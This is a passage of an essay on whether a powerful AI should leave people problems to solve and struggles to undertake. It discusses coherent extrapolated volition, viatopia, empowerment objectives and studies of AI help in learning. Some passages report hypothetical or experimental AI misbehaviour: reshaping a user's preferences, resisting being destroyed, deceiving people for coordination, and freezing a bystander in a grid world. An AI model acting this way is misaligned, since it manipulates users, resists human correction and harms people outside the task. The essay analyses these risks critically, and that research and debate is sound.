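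The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses a general version of this problem, which AI researchers call extremal Goodhart. A slightly wrong measure of value may agree well with the right one over a limited range of familiar options. A powerful optimiser searches a much larger range, where the two may disagree, so the option with the highest measured value may be no better than one picked at random. Carlsmith says the argument isn't airtight, because it still needs an account of when and why the two measures stop agreeing. In the illustration, they stop agreeing as soon as the system can make people's lives worse.

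### Asking what people would want

Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 that designers should build a system that works out what people would want, rather than write down the good themselves. In his example, a man called Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition, because Fred would choose box B if he knew where the diamond was.

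The system would ask the same sort of question about all of humanity, estimating what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up farther together. It would act only where these extrapolated wishes agreed, which is why he called the result coherent extrapolated volition. Agreement would depend on how strong and clear the wishes were as well as how many people held them, so a strong and settled preference among 10% of people might outweigh a weak and confused one among 60%.

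Yudkowsky lists several reasons for the system to hold back. It may be unable to predict what someone would want, which he calls spread. The wish may be too distant for the person to understand as she is now. Or the wish may contradict itself, which he calls muddle, as with someone who wouldn't want a banana if he got one but would complain if he didn't. Mill in 1826 looks rather like this, since he wanted his reforms until he imagined having them, but the mathematician doesn't, because the mathematician's ranking of histories is consistent.

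He also thought the system should need more agreement to push people towards a particular future than to keep them away from one. Suppose people's distant future selves would probably attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody today could understand. That would be a good reason to stop people destroying existing cheesecakes, though perhaps not to fill everyone's life with cheesecake. Similarly, a system might be too unsure of the value of unsolved problems to create new ones, but still have reason not to solve all the existing ones at once.

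Before he finished the essay, Yudkowsky decided that these rules about agreement might not belong in the starting design, because they could make a poor design too hard to replace. He reached the same conclusion about the suggestion that the system should set a few simple background rules and leave the details of individual lives alone. He wanted the first system only to work out what arrangement people would choose, which might be something else.

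Yudkowsky said that writing the proposal as an ordinary computer program would be "a thousand lightyears beyond hopeless", so the designers would have to teach a generally intelligent AI to do the extrapolating. They would also need a way to check the result, and he considered appointing a Last Judge, who would look at the predicted future and answer yes or no. But a judge who could prevent a disaster could also prevent moral progress. Yudkowsky pointed out that Americans of 1800 might have vetoed the America of 2000, and that even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, he considered the proposal obsolete almost as soon as he had published it.

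People's values may also fail to converge, however long they reflect. Carlsmith calls the assumption that they will converge a strong and convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Some of his friends are content with the idea of repeating one ideal experience forever or living in an experience machine, while Yudkowsky thinks such futures would lose almost everything of value. They disagree about the value of striving, and it is hard to see what further fact would settle it.

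Yudkowsky's system would leave options open where humanity's course was unpredictable, and wait for people to decide. This would be good enough for much of the disagreement about striving. A follower of Epicurus could rest in his garden while a climber looked for a harder mountain, and the system wouldn't have to decide which was living better.

### Values that keep changing

The science fiction writer Bridgett Kay described a dilemma about such systems on LessWrong, an online forum for AI and rationality. A system that followed most people's current values would stifle social and scientific progress, while one that followed idealised future values would have to impose them on people who mostly opposed them. Kay didn't think other designs would do better. An obedient system would grant foolish wishes, and one wise enough to refuse them would be useless as a tool. If a system guided people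 perfectly, at exactly the pace they were ready for, she thought they couldn't tell its help apart from growing up on their own, so it might as well do nothing.

Kay was asking for criticism and suspected a mistake. Her reasoning reminded her of the idea that every good thing requires an equal amount of human labour and suffering, which she doesn't believe.

One reader replied that people already value future progress, so a system that followed their present values wouldn't stop it. Kay admitted she hadn't thought about this enough, but worried that the system might put progress off forever, because the future never becomes the present. Her worry applies to a system that treats progress as a single event to schedule. But people who want progress want things to change over the years, so a system that kept postponing change would already be going against their present values.

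It is hard to know which changes in people's values a system should follow. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) discusses people who judged how to allocate kidneys and sometimes answered differently when they saw the same scenario again. If they changed their minds because they had thought more carefully, a system should probably follow the later answer. If their views were still forming, it should ask them about more cases before settling on an answer.

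*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) considers a system that aims at what people would want if they were better informed. That aim works for Fred and his diamond, but not for someone whose informed preferences change, perhaps because she has deliberately become a different kind of person.

The system may also change what people want. In an example from *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Alice has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future requests she makes for unhealthy food. If she later asks for some, it isn't clear whether the assistant should follow her earlier instruction or her new request. An assistant that aimed only to maximise her future satisfaction would have a reason to change her tastes into ones it could easily satisfy. Similarly, it might be easier for a system to make a learner stop caring about the violin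 than to help her through four months of practice. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that a standard based only on satisfying people's expressed preferences can't distinguish a system that respects their agency from one that shapes what they want.

Seth Herd, who works on AI alignment, replied to Kay that nobody knows how to align a system with human values, but that a very capable AI could still be useful by taking instructions from people who were, he hoped, trustworthy. "Do what this person meant" is easier to specify than everything humanity values, and the person could change her mind and tell the system to shut down. Herd agreed that future values depend on how people reach them. People would take a different path with an AI's help, but he expected it to be a better one, with less war and fewer early deaths.

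This is a good answer to Kay's claim that no useful design is possible. But it leaves open what anyone should ask for, and Herd admits that many people controlling many such systems might end up in severe conflict. It also makes the outcome depend on who gives the instructions. Someone who believed that struggle was good for other people could tell the system to withhold cures, and it would obey.

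### Putting off the decision

Herd also mentioned a system that would aim to help humanity through a long reflection. The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord have promoted the idea of such a reflection, which Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) describes as a stable period in which people are safe from calamity and debate what a good life and a flourishing society would be. They would avoid irreversible steps, such as settling distant galaxies according to one set of values, until they had a better idea of what they wanted. Suggested lengths for this period range from centuries to millions of years.

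During such a period, nobody would have to decide whether a good future needs striving, and the debate would give people something difficult to do. But the period might be impossible to arrange. Many small choices can add up within a few decades to changes that would be too hard to reverse, even if nobody meant to decide anything momentous. Critics argue that preventing this for centuries would take something close to a world government, with far more control over people's lives than preventing nuclear war requires. Later generations might also come to see endless debate as the proper way to live and never agree to stop.

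Someone who values striving for its own sake may not mind an enquiry that never ends, as long as nobody has to stay ill or hungry while it goes on. But she would object to the government if it stopped people from acting on their conclusions.

### Aiming for a good position

More recent work still advises against deciding too soon but no longer calls for a single long pause. Much of it comes from Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for very capable AI. *Introducing Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) argues that people concerned about the future have concentrated on avoiding catastrophe and neglected how good the world would be if it survived.

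MacAskill illustrates this with a calculation. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century, and that if it survives, the future will be only 10% as good as it could be. Making survival certain would add a 20% chance of that future, an expected gain of 2% of the best possible value. Making the future as good as possible if humanity survives would add the missing 90% with an 80% chance, an expected gain of 72%, or 36 times as much. He says these figures are close to his own views, but he is less sure that anyone can do much to improve the future in this way.

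The 10% is the controversial part. *No Easy Eutopia*, by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse in the same Forethought series, describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. It argues that even this world could lose most of its potential value, for instance by mistreating digital minds or staying far too small.

MacAskill and Moorhouse reason that a future's value may depend on many factors multiplied together. If nine out of ten factors are perfect and the other is at a tenth of its possible level, the average is 91% but the product is only 10%. If striving is one of the factors, a world with almost none would be far less valuable than it could be, however well everything else went. If the factors are added instead, other goods could make up for much of the loss of striving, as Lederman thinks they could for the loss of work.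 MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that their view has the surprising implication that we should hope for a 60% chance of a near-best future and a 40% chance of extinction over the certainty of many futures that seem wonderful. They add that hoping for such a gamble doesn't mean it would be right to take it.

MacAskill proposes aiming for what he calls viatopia, a state of society from which people could steer towards a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. He prefers this to designing a better utopia because he thinks we have almost no idea what the best futures would be like, and past utopias often look dreadful to later generations. Similarly, a teenager who doesn't know what she wants to do can still see that a good education would help. Forethought suggests that a viatopia might have material abundance, very little risk of catastrophe, many futures still open, and good ways of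 reflecting and deciding together. People in a viatopia might cure pneumonia early, since hardly any plan for the future requires anyone to have it, and decide later how much help they want with mathematics.

To keep the future open, Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) recommends that major new laws and institutions expire unless people renew them, perhaps after 20 years. Thomas Jefferson wanted every law to lapse after 19 years. Intelsat, an international satellite project, began under interim agreements, which helped persuade other countries to join the United States in it. If a government asked an AI to enforce a rule about how much hardship people should keep, an expiry date would let people who had lived under the rule reconsider it.

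The same essay argues that it is probably easier to give an AI a good enough way of reflecting on values than a good enough set of values. A system that reasons slightly badly about ethics may notice and correct its mistakes, whereas one with slightly wrong values will probably try to keep them. Unlike the optimiser with the scoring rule, which would keep knocking the woman down every January, a system that could learn from her complaints might stop after the first year. MacAskill doubts that AI companies will build systems that revise their moral views, because companies want predictable behaviour. He also accepts that such systems may be harder to keep under human control.

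Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, goes much further, arguing that people should eventually let AIs make most high-stakes decisions because AIs could be wiser, kinder and faster than any government. One answer to the worry that this would disenfranchise people is that, on some views, a way of making decisions is good if the decisions are good. But aiming for that would again count only results, and people who find purpose in politics want to help make the decisions. An answer that fits their wishes better is that people could keep control of nearby resources and of the decisions they care about most, while AIs looked after the rest of space.

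A viatopia has to lead somewhere, at least in principle. A reader of Forethought's newsletter asked whether society should instead aim for viatopia "all the way down" and never give a final answer. Such a society would always have an important question to work on, which should appeal to anyone who accepts premise 1. But it couldn't postpone every decision, because some problems, such as a child's untreated illness, need attention soon.

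### Whether the question comes too early

Debating whether a powerful AI should leave people something to strive for may be premature if nobody can reliably give it any goal. Yudkowsky made this objection to his own subject in 2004, when he compared arguing about what a friendly AI should want to planning the victory party before winning the battle. He thought such arguments attracted people because they were easier and more fun than the technical work.

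Later writers have given more specific reasons for waiting. In *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* (2025), Herd says following instructions is already the main goal developers try to give their systems, and will probably remain so until the first AIs with general human-level abilities. He has become more confident that developers will try this and less confident that it will be easy, so he wants people to look for its likely failures before anyone launches such a system. Even Bentham's Bulldog, who hopes to hand most decisions to AIs, says current systems lack consistent preferences over time and should first prove themselves on smaller decisions, such as running a company.

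Arguing about the final goal too soon could also do harm. Carlsmith notes that asking whose values an AI should have can divide people and encourage them to race one another, even though the answer won't matter if the race kills everyone.

This is a strong reason not to spend scarce engineering time building a theory of striving into today's systems, but a weaker reason to stop thinking about the question, since philosophers can work on it while engineers work on control. Yudkowsky himself said that a project can fail at the last step as easily as at the first. MacAskill worries that some early decisions, such as who controls the first superintelligent system, could settle a great deal before anyone has discussed what the system is for. Even a system that only follows instructions would raise the question as soon as someone asked it to prove every open conjecture.

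## When a system should leave a problem for people to solve

Asking a system to prove every open conjecture is different from asking it to cure every disease. Yudkowsky once suggested a way to tell such requests apart. He described the purpose of a friendly superintelligence, though not its exact decision rule, as fixing the problems that are more important to solve immediately than to solve ourselves, and leaving the rest to people.

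### A disease, some homework and a conjecture

The rule is easiest to apply to a fatal disease. Yudkowsky puts the number of people who die of old age at a hundred thousand a day. If a system could prevent these deaths but left the problem to human researchers who took ten years to solve it, about 365 million people would die in the meantime. Nothing the researchers gained from making the discovery themselves could justify those deaths. Critics are right that leaving problems unsolved lets people die, but Yudkowsky's rule already requires the system to solve this one.

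Suppose a twelve-year-old girl has to solve 3*x* + 5 = 20 for homework. A machine could tell her at once that *x* is 5, but nobody needs the number. Her teacher set the problem so that she would learn to solve equations, and she won't learn that by copying the answer. Her effort matters more than speed, so the machine should leave the problem to her. But if she has been stuck for an hour and is close to tears, the machine could give her a hint, explain the first step or work through a similar equation. The rule only covers whether to solve a problem or leave it, so it doesn't help to choose among these options.

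An open question in mathematics is harder still. A mathematician wants to prove her conjecture herself, but she may have an 85-year-old colleague who has wondered about it all his life and wants to see a proof before he dies. "Our own efforts" covers both of them, yet she wants the system to leave the problem alone and he wants the system to solve it. Nor can anyone be sure that the proof has no urgent use. Number theory looked useless for centuries, and banks now rely on it to keep payments secure.

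If a system waits, it can still publish the proof next year, but once it has published, it can't give people back the chance to find the proof themselves. That is a good reason to wait when nothing urgent depends on the answer. The system could also show the proof privately to the old man if he promised to keep it to himself, but such promises get harder to rely on as more people ask.

### The $250 gift

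Even a system that picks the right problems can help in the wrong way. Yudkowsky's *Free to Optimize* describes two ways help can weaken people. Help can be so strong that what happens to a person no longer depends on her choices. Or she can trust it so much that she no longer feels any need to use her own abilities. Human parents can't predict or steer their children closely enough to do much of the first, but some do the second, for instance by leaving a child so much money that she has little reason to do anything.

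He illustrates the first danger with an AI whose goal is for a woman to have at least $1,000,000. It can predict that she will earn $999,750 by herself, so it gives her $250 and leaves. She works as she would have anyway and ends up with exactly $1,000,000.

Yudkowsky imagines two people arguing about this. One says she made 99.975% of the money by her own strength. The other says that she made no difference, because if she had planned to do nothing, the AI would have predicted that and given her the whole million. The first objects that the AI has already gone, so if she stopped working now she would have only $250. The second answers that the AI gave her so little only because it foresaw that she would work.

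On the second view, an AI that gave her a flat $1,000,000 would have interfered less, even though it gave her four thousand times as much. The table shows why.

| What she earns | Her total if the AI makes up the shortfall | Her total if the AI gives her a flat $1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 |
| $999,750 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |

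If an AI makes up whatever a person falls short by, she gains nothing from her own effort, just as someone gains nothing from earning a dollar if the benefits office then takes a dollar away. If the AI gives her a fixed amount instead, she keeps whatever she adds.

The flat gift leaves her free only if the AI doesn't care what she ends up with. If it had chosen the gift so that she would have exactly $1,999,750, she would be as constrained as before. So her freedom seems to depend on how the AI reached its decision, even when the gift is the same. Yudkowsky accepts this, because people care about how some things come about.

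A reader of the essay suggested a simpler test, asking what the AI would have done if she had worked harder or less hard. Another reader added that the result should change in proportion to the change in her effort. This is an improvement because outsiders could check it by comparing how the AI treats people who work different amounts, without knowing its reasons.

The flat gift doesn't reduce Yudkowsky's second danger and may increase it. A woman with a million dollars in the bank has less reason to work than one with $250. The example shows that a large gift can constrain someone less than a small one, but not that large gifts are harmless.

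### Hidden help and stable rules

A system could try to avoid the second danger by hiding its help. It might tell a climber that nobody will rescue her, let her climb as carefully as if that were true, and catch her if she slips. Yudkowsky rejects this because people want to steer their own lives, not just believe that they do. He compares this to wanting a love affair with a real person rather than a convincing puppet. The climber could also object that the system had lied to her about how safe she was, which she needed to know to decide whether to climb.

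People who are openly promised help may still take care to avoid needing it. Climbers know that mountain rescue teams exist, and most still check their ropes, because being rescued is slow, cold and embarrassing. A system could likewise tell people in advance which dangers it would save them from and how quickly it would help.

Yudkowsky goes further and proposes that a superintelligence might give people a world with kinder rules, stable and simple enough to understand, and otherwise stay out of their lives. He got the idea from learning that when courts follow earlier decisions, they make the law predictable, so that people can sign contracts and make plans. Gravity is predictable too, and because people know it has no exceptions, they learn to build aircraft that fly instead of praying to it. He knows of no form of help that would harm people less, but says he is only human.

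For example, a rule might be that any hospital can cure any disease for anyone who asks. People would soon take this for granted and get on with other things, as they now do with clean water. But the system wouldn't arrange a violinist's career so that she met the right teacher at the right moment.

One reader doubted that kinder rules could be simple. A rule against accidental deaths, the reader argued, needs something intelligent to decide what counts as an accident, so people might end up living under an alien mind that seemed to be a law of nature. The reader thought such a mind might be easier to predict if it seemed like a person. Yudkowsky replied that people can predict judges, despite their complicated reasoning, because people think in much the same way, but that a mind far more intelligent than any judge would be harder to predict. He also criticizes modern law because nobody can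 know all of it any more.

Fixed rules can have cruel results in cases their designers didn't foresee. Gravity has no exception for a toddler who climbs out of a window. If the system's rules didn't cover her either, it would have to break them or let her fall, and almost anyone would want it to break them. The designers could avoid some of these cases by writing protection from mortal danger into the rules from the start, with exceptions for adults who have chosen a risk.

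### Choice measured in bits

Researchers have a measure of how much a person's choices affect what happens, which they call empowerment. It is the largest amount of information that her actions could carry about a later outcome. For any way of choosing her actions,

information = uncertainty about the outcome − uncertainty left once we know what she did

and her empowerment is the highest value she could reach by choosing differently.

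Suppose a woman has eight buttons, each of which brings about a different outcome. Anyone who doesn't know which button she will press faces eight equally likely outcomes, or log₂ 8 = 3 bits of uncertainty. Knowing the button removes all of that uncertainty, so she has 3 bits of empowerment. If an assistant decides the outcome for her, the buttons do nothing and she has 0 bits, even if it picks the outcome she wanted.

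Partial interference reduces her empowerment more than one might expect. Suppose the assistant ignores her button half the time and picks an outcome at random. She still gets what she chose 9 times in 16, because the random pick sometimes matches her choice. But knowing her choice still leaves about 2.22 bits of uncertainty about the outcome, so her empowerment falls to 0.78 bits, roughly a quarter of what it was.

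The measure fits Yudkowsky's example well. When the AI makes up any shortfall, the woman's total is the same whatever she earns below a million, whereas with the flat gift every dollar she earns adds to it. Curing a disease also scores well on the measure, since a woman too ill to leave her bed can bring about very little.

### Assistants that clear the way

*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) was an early test of empowerment as a goal for assistants that help real people. The paper describes someone trying to get down a hallway blocked by heavy objects. A robot could carry him to the end, or it could move the objects and let him walk wherever he likes. The paper's method favours moving the objects, because the robot can do that without knowing where he is going.

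In one simulation, four blocks surrounded a person in the middle of a grid. One assistant tried to guess where the person wanted to go. When it considered two possible destinations and one was right, the person always got there, in about 2.6 steps. When neither was right, the person succeeded 55% of the time, because the assistant sometimes pushed a block onto the square the person wanted to reach. With an assistant that maximised the person's empowerment instead, the person always succeeded but needed about 4.8 steps.

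Du and colleagues then asked 20 people to play *Lunar Lander*, a difficult game about landing a spacecraft, with an AI copilot. They gave one version of the copilot a bonus for keeping the craft controllable, which they used as a rough substitute for empowerment. Players landed successfully 33% of the time with the bonus and 17% of the time without it. But when the researchers made the bonus too large, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, because a craft can move in more directions in the air than after it has landed.

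Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to assistants that suggest code. They used a language model to judge how predictable each next stretch of code was in existing programs. They then trained their assistant to write only the predictable part and stop, so that the programmer made the next real decision.

Eighteen people tried this assistant and an ordinary one without knowing which was which, and 14 said they would enjoy using this one more. It made about 208 suggestions per person, of which people accepted 8%, while the ordinary one made 333, of which they accepted 6%. Its suggestions were also about half as long, so some people may have liked it because it interrupted them less, not because it left them the decisions. All the tasks were short competition problems, so the results may not apply well to ordinary programming.

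The larger difficulty is that predictable work can still matter to the person doing it. An experienced programmer is glad to skip lines she has written many times, but the girl with the equation still needs to learn to write the predictable next line herself.

### What the measure leaves out

Empowerment measures what people can bring about, regardless of how hard they have to work for it. A machine that would produce any of eight finished novels at the press of a button would give its owner 3 bits of empowerment, even though she would have written nothing. In Suits's utopia, where people can order whatever they want by telepathy, everyone is extremely empowered. So a system that maximised empowerment would protect people's choices, but it would protect striving only for those who chose to do things the hard way.

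It would also treat commitments as losses. A man who promises to build his friend a bookcase can no longer do whatever he likes with his weekend, but the promise gives his work a point. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) names this as perhaps the main safety risk of the approach, because people sometimes pursue goals that limit their ability to pursue others. It adds that anyone could make such an assistant minimise people's empowerment by changing one sign in the formula.

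Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, try to repair the measure by counting goals that a person could actually reach. They start with the probability, *C*, that she would attain each possible goal if she tried, reduced for any delay. A natural version of their formula for her power is

power = log₂ (sum of *C*² over all her possible goals)

Squaring the probabilities makes reliable options count for more. Someone who could be sure of reaching any one of eight goals still has 3 bits, but someone with a 50% chance of reaching each of four goals has log₂ (4 × 0.5²), or 0 bits, the same as someone who is sure of reaching one goal and has no others.

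Because people make mistakes, an assistant designed this way would avoid giving them too many options and would sometimes check that they meant an order before carrying it out. Heitzig and Potham calculate that, in one simple case where people give the wrong order 10% of the time, it should ask for confirmation once. It would also make binding promises about how it would respond to people's choices, so that they could plan. Yudkowsky wanted stable rules for a similar reason.

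Some other consequences are less welcome. The assistant would often allow people to pause it, but it would usually stop them from destroying it, because they would permanently lose its help. It might make discoveries that only it could understand, and so gain more power than it gave people. It might even deceive people about how others were going to behave, if false beliefs would help them coordinate. These results come from small mathematical models and informal reasoning, and Heitzig and Potham ask others to look for flaws. But the deception example shows that an assistant could increase people's power, as the formula measures it, through the kind of hidden help that Yudkowsky rejects.

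Helping one person can also take choices away from another. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained assistants to help a user in a small grid world that also contained a bystander. Compared with an assistant acting at random, assistants that maximised the user's empowerment, or influence, reduced the bystander's in 27% to 56% of the layouts, depending on what the assistant could do. Assistants that guessed the user's goal reduced it in 49% to 96%. The highest figure came from assistants that could freeze the bystander for three steps, which they did when the bystander moved about near the user.

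When Yang and colleagues told an assistant to care equally about the user and the bystander, the bystander did better in about half of the layouts where the first assistant had done damage, but the user reached fewer goals. They point out that nobody has a correct answer for how much weight each person should get.

### What present AI help does to students and workers

Today's AI systems are far from able to solve every problem, but they can already do a good deal of homework. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested how using such systems affects learning. According to PsyPost, the trial took place in autumn 2023 at a large high school in Turkey, with nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms. The students had four 90-minute sessions of mathematics practice. One group had only textbooks and notes. A second had GPT Base,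 which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. A third had GPT Tutor, which used teachers' input and gave hints rather than answers, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

Bastani and colleagues found that AI help improved students' work while they had it. On a later exam without it, the GPT Base group did 17% worse than students who had only ever had their books, while the GPT Tutor group did about as well as those students. The researchers concluded that the GPT Base students had used the system as a crutch.

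The students were free to ask GPT Base for explanations and work out the answers themselves. So letting people choose how much help to take isn't enough, at least for fifteen-year-olds who want to finish an exercise. The trial used GPT-4, and newer systems are far more capable. A system that makes fewer mistakes could teach better, but it could also tempt students even more to rely on it.

AI help doesn't always hurt learning. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports a study of 274 people. Those who received mathematics help written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for those who got no help. Their gains were statistically indistinguishable from those of people who got help written by human tutors. The two studies suggest that the form of the help matters more than whether a machine gives it. If so, a machine could help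 the girl with the equation without solving it for her.

Even if people keep their skills, they might stop wanting to use them. *Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human’s intrinsic motivation* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports four online experiments with 3,562 people. According to Fortune (2025), some participants used ChatGPT for a first task and then did a second without it, while others did both unaided. The tasks included writing a performance review for a subordinate.

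ChatGPT improved the first piece of work, but the improvement didn't carry over to the second. Wu and colleagues found that people who went from working with AI to working alone felt more in control but less motivated and more bored. The researchers think people feel disconnected from work when they aren't fully in charge of it.

Another possible explanation is that writing a second document alone seems tedious to someone who has just watched a machine write the first one in seconds. If so, the boredom might pass once she got used to working alone again, but short experiments can't show whether it would. They also can't show how people who had never had to do such work would feel. Few people would miss writing performance reviews, so we can learn little from the result about work they love.

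Creative work may be more sensitive to how much a system takes over. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* reports that when people play only a passive part in the early creative stages, they can be less satisfied and the work can be worse. Better writers may lose the most from being left out. This fits the idea that people want to do the part of the work that involves making decisions.

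*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for a different kind of loss in real conversations with AI assistants. It treats acting on one's own values as central to empowerment, so an assistant that substitutes its judgement for the user's can disempower her even if the intent is good. But it accepts that people can lose a skill because of technology without becoming less empowered. Someone who can no longer do long division because she always has a calculator may still run her life exactly as she wants.

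That is a sensible way to judge most lost skills, but it would miss some losses that matter here. A student who wanted to become a mathematician and let a machine do her exercises has lost something she needed for her own goal. The researchers could also examine only one conversation at a time, for privacy reasons, so they couldn't see whether someone was giving up a skill over several years.

### Whether removing friction removes meaning

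Some writers on AI alignment think the danger goes well beyond lost skills. In an essay on an online forum, they argue that people created meaning because they faced limits and obstacles, or friction, including tragedy and death. If humanity ever overcame every obstacle, they think, it would have no reason to keep striving. Handing the problem to a superintelligent AI would be like letting a chess program finish your game, which might be the best way to win but would mean you were no longer playing.

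The writers ask whether this is a kind of Stockholm syndrome, in which people have come to love what torments them, and deny that it is. They say that people should keep fighting disease and celebrate each victory, but will need something to live for afterwards. For AI systems, they recommend public limits, vetoes, laws that expire, and introducing nothing that people couldn't later undo.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz takes a more moderate view, which they reject. He thinks that friction is bad by default but that some of it supports things people value. Spending an hour on a form is usually a waste of time, but an hour's walk to a friend's house may be why the two friends have time to talk. On this view, someone who wants to keep an obstacle has to say what it does for people.

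That seems the better starting point, because "friction" covers very different things. A beginner finds the violin hard to play, a teenager's parents refuse to let her stay out, and a tumour keeps growing. The first two can help a person become who she is without making her life worse than it ought to be. The tumour makes her life worse, and she can't be expected to put up with it to give other people's lives meaning. The science fiction story *Border Guards* makes a similar point about heroes. In the story, there would never be another Gandhi or Mandela, which is a kind of loss. Some great leaders would have kept humanity in misery for ever to provide a setting for heroism, but the downtrodden had better things to do with their lives.

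Avoiding what can't be undone doesn't always mean waiting. It is good advice to hold back from publishing a proof or rewriting human nature when the result would be permanent, but a person who dies while others debate whether to release a cure can't be brought back.

### Who decides which problems to leave

Any system that leaves some problems for people to solve needs a basis for selecting them. Yudkowsky's rule doesn't specify how much people's own efforts are worth, and the formulas for empowerment don't remove the need to decide.

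Heitzig and Potham's proposal involves such a decision. Their formula for combining everyone's power contains a number that controls how strongly the system protects the people with the least power. Suppose everyone starts with 1 bit, which is a choice between two things. If the number is 3, no gain to seven other people, however large, can justify taking away one person's only choice, but a large enough gain to eight could. Changing the number to 4 raises the limit from seven people to fifteen. No one can determine mathematically which number is right, and most of the people living under such a system might never learn that someone had chosen it.

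Helping users doesn't always help everyone else, either. *Agentic AI* (2026) cites the right to have information about oneself erased from the internet. This right gives more power to the person who wants the information gone and less to those who want to publish or find it. The mathematician and her old colleague have a similar conflict over the proof.

Many cases are easier because the person who lacks something can decide for herself. A patient can ask for a cure, and a violinist can refuse a machine that would teach her a sonata overnight. The system should offer help to someone who is badly off without waiting for her to ask, since she may be too ill or too young to do so, but it can wait if she is only learning something. She might also want to decide in advance how much help to accept. For example, a student could ask in September to be given only hints, even if she later begs for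 answers the night before a test.

People who share a problem, such as the conjecture, need to decide together what a system should do about it. Mathematicians could ask the system to hold back its proofs for five years at a time and publish one early if somebody found an urgent use for it. The mathematician would know how long she had to find a proof herself, but her colleague, who is 85, could fairly complain that five years may be too long to wait.
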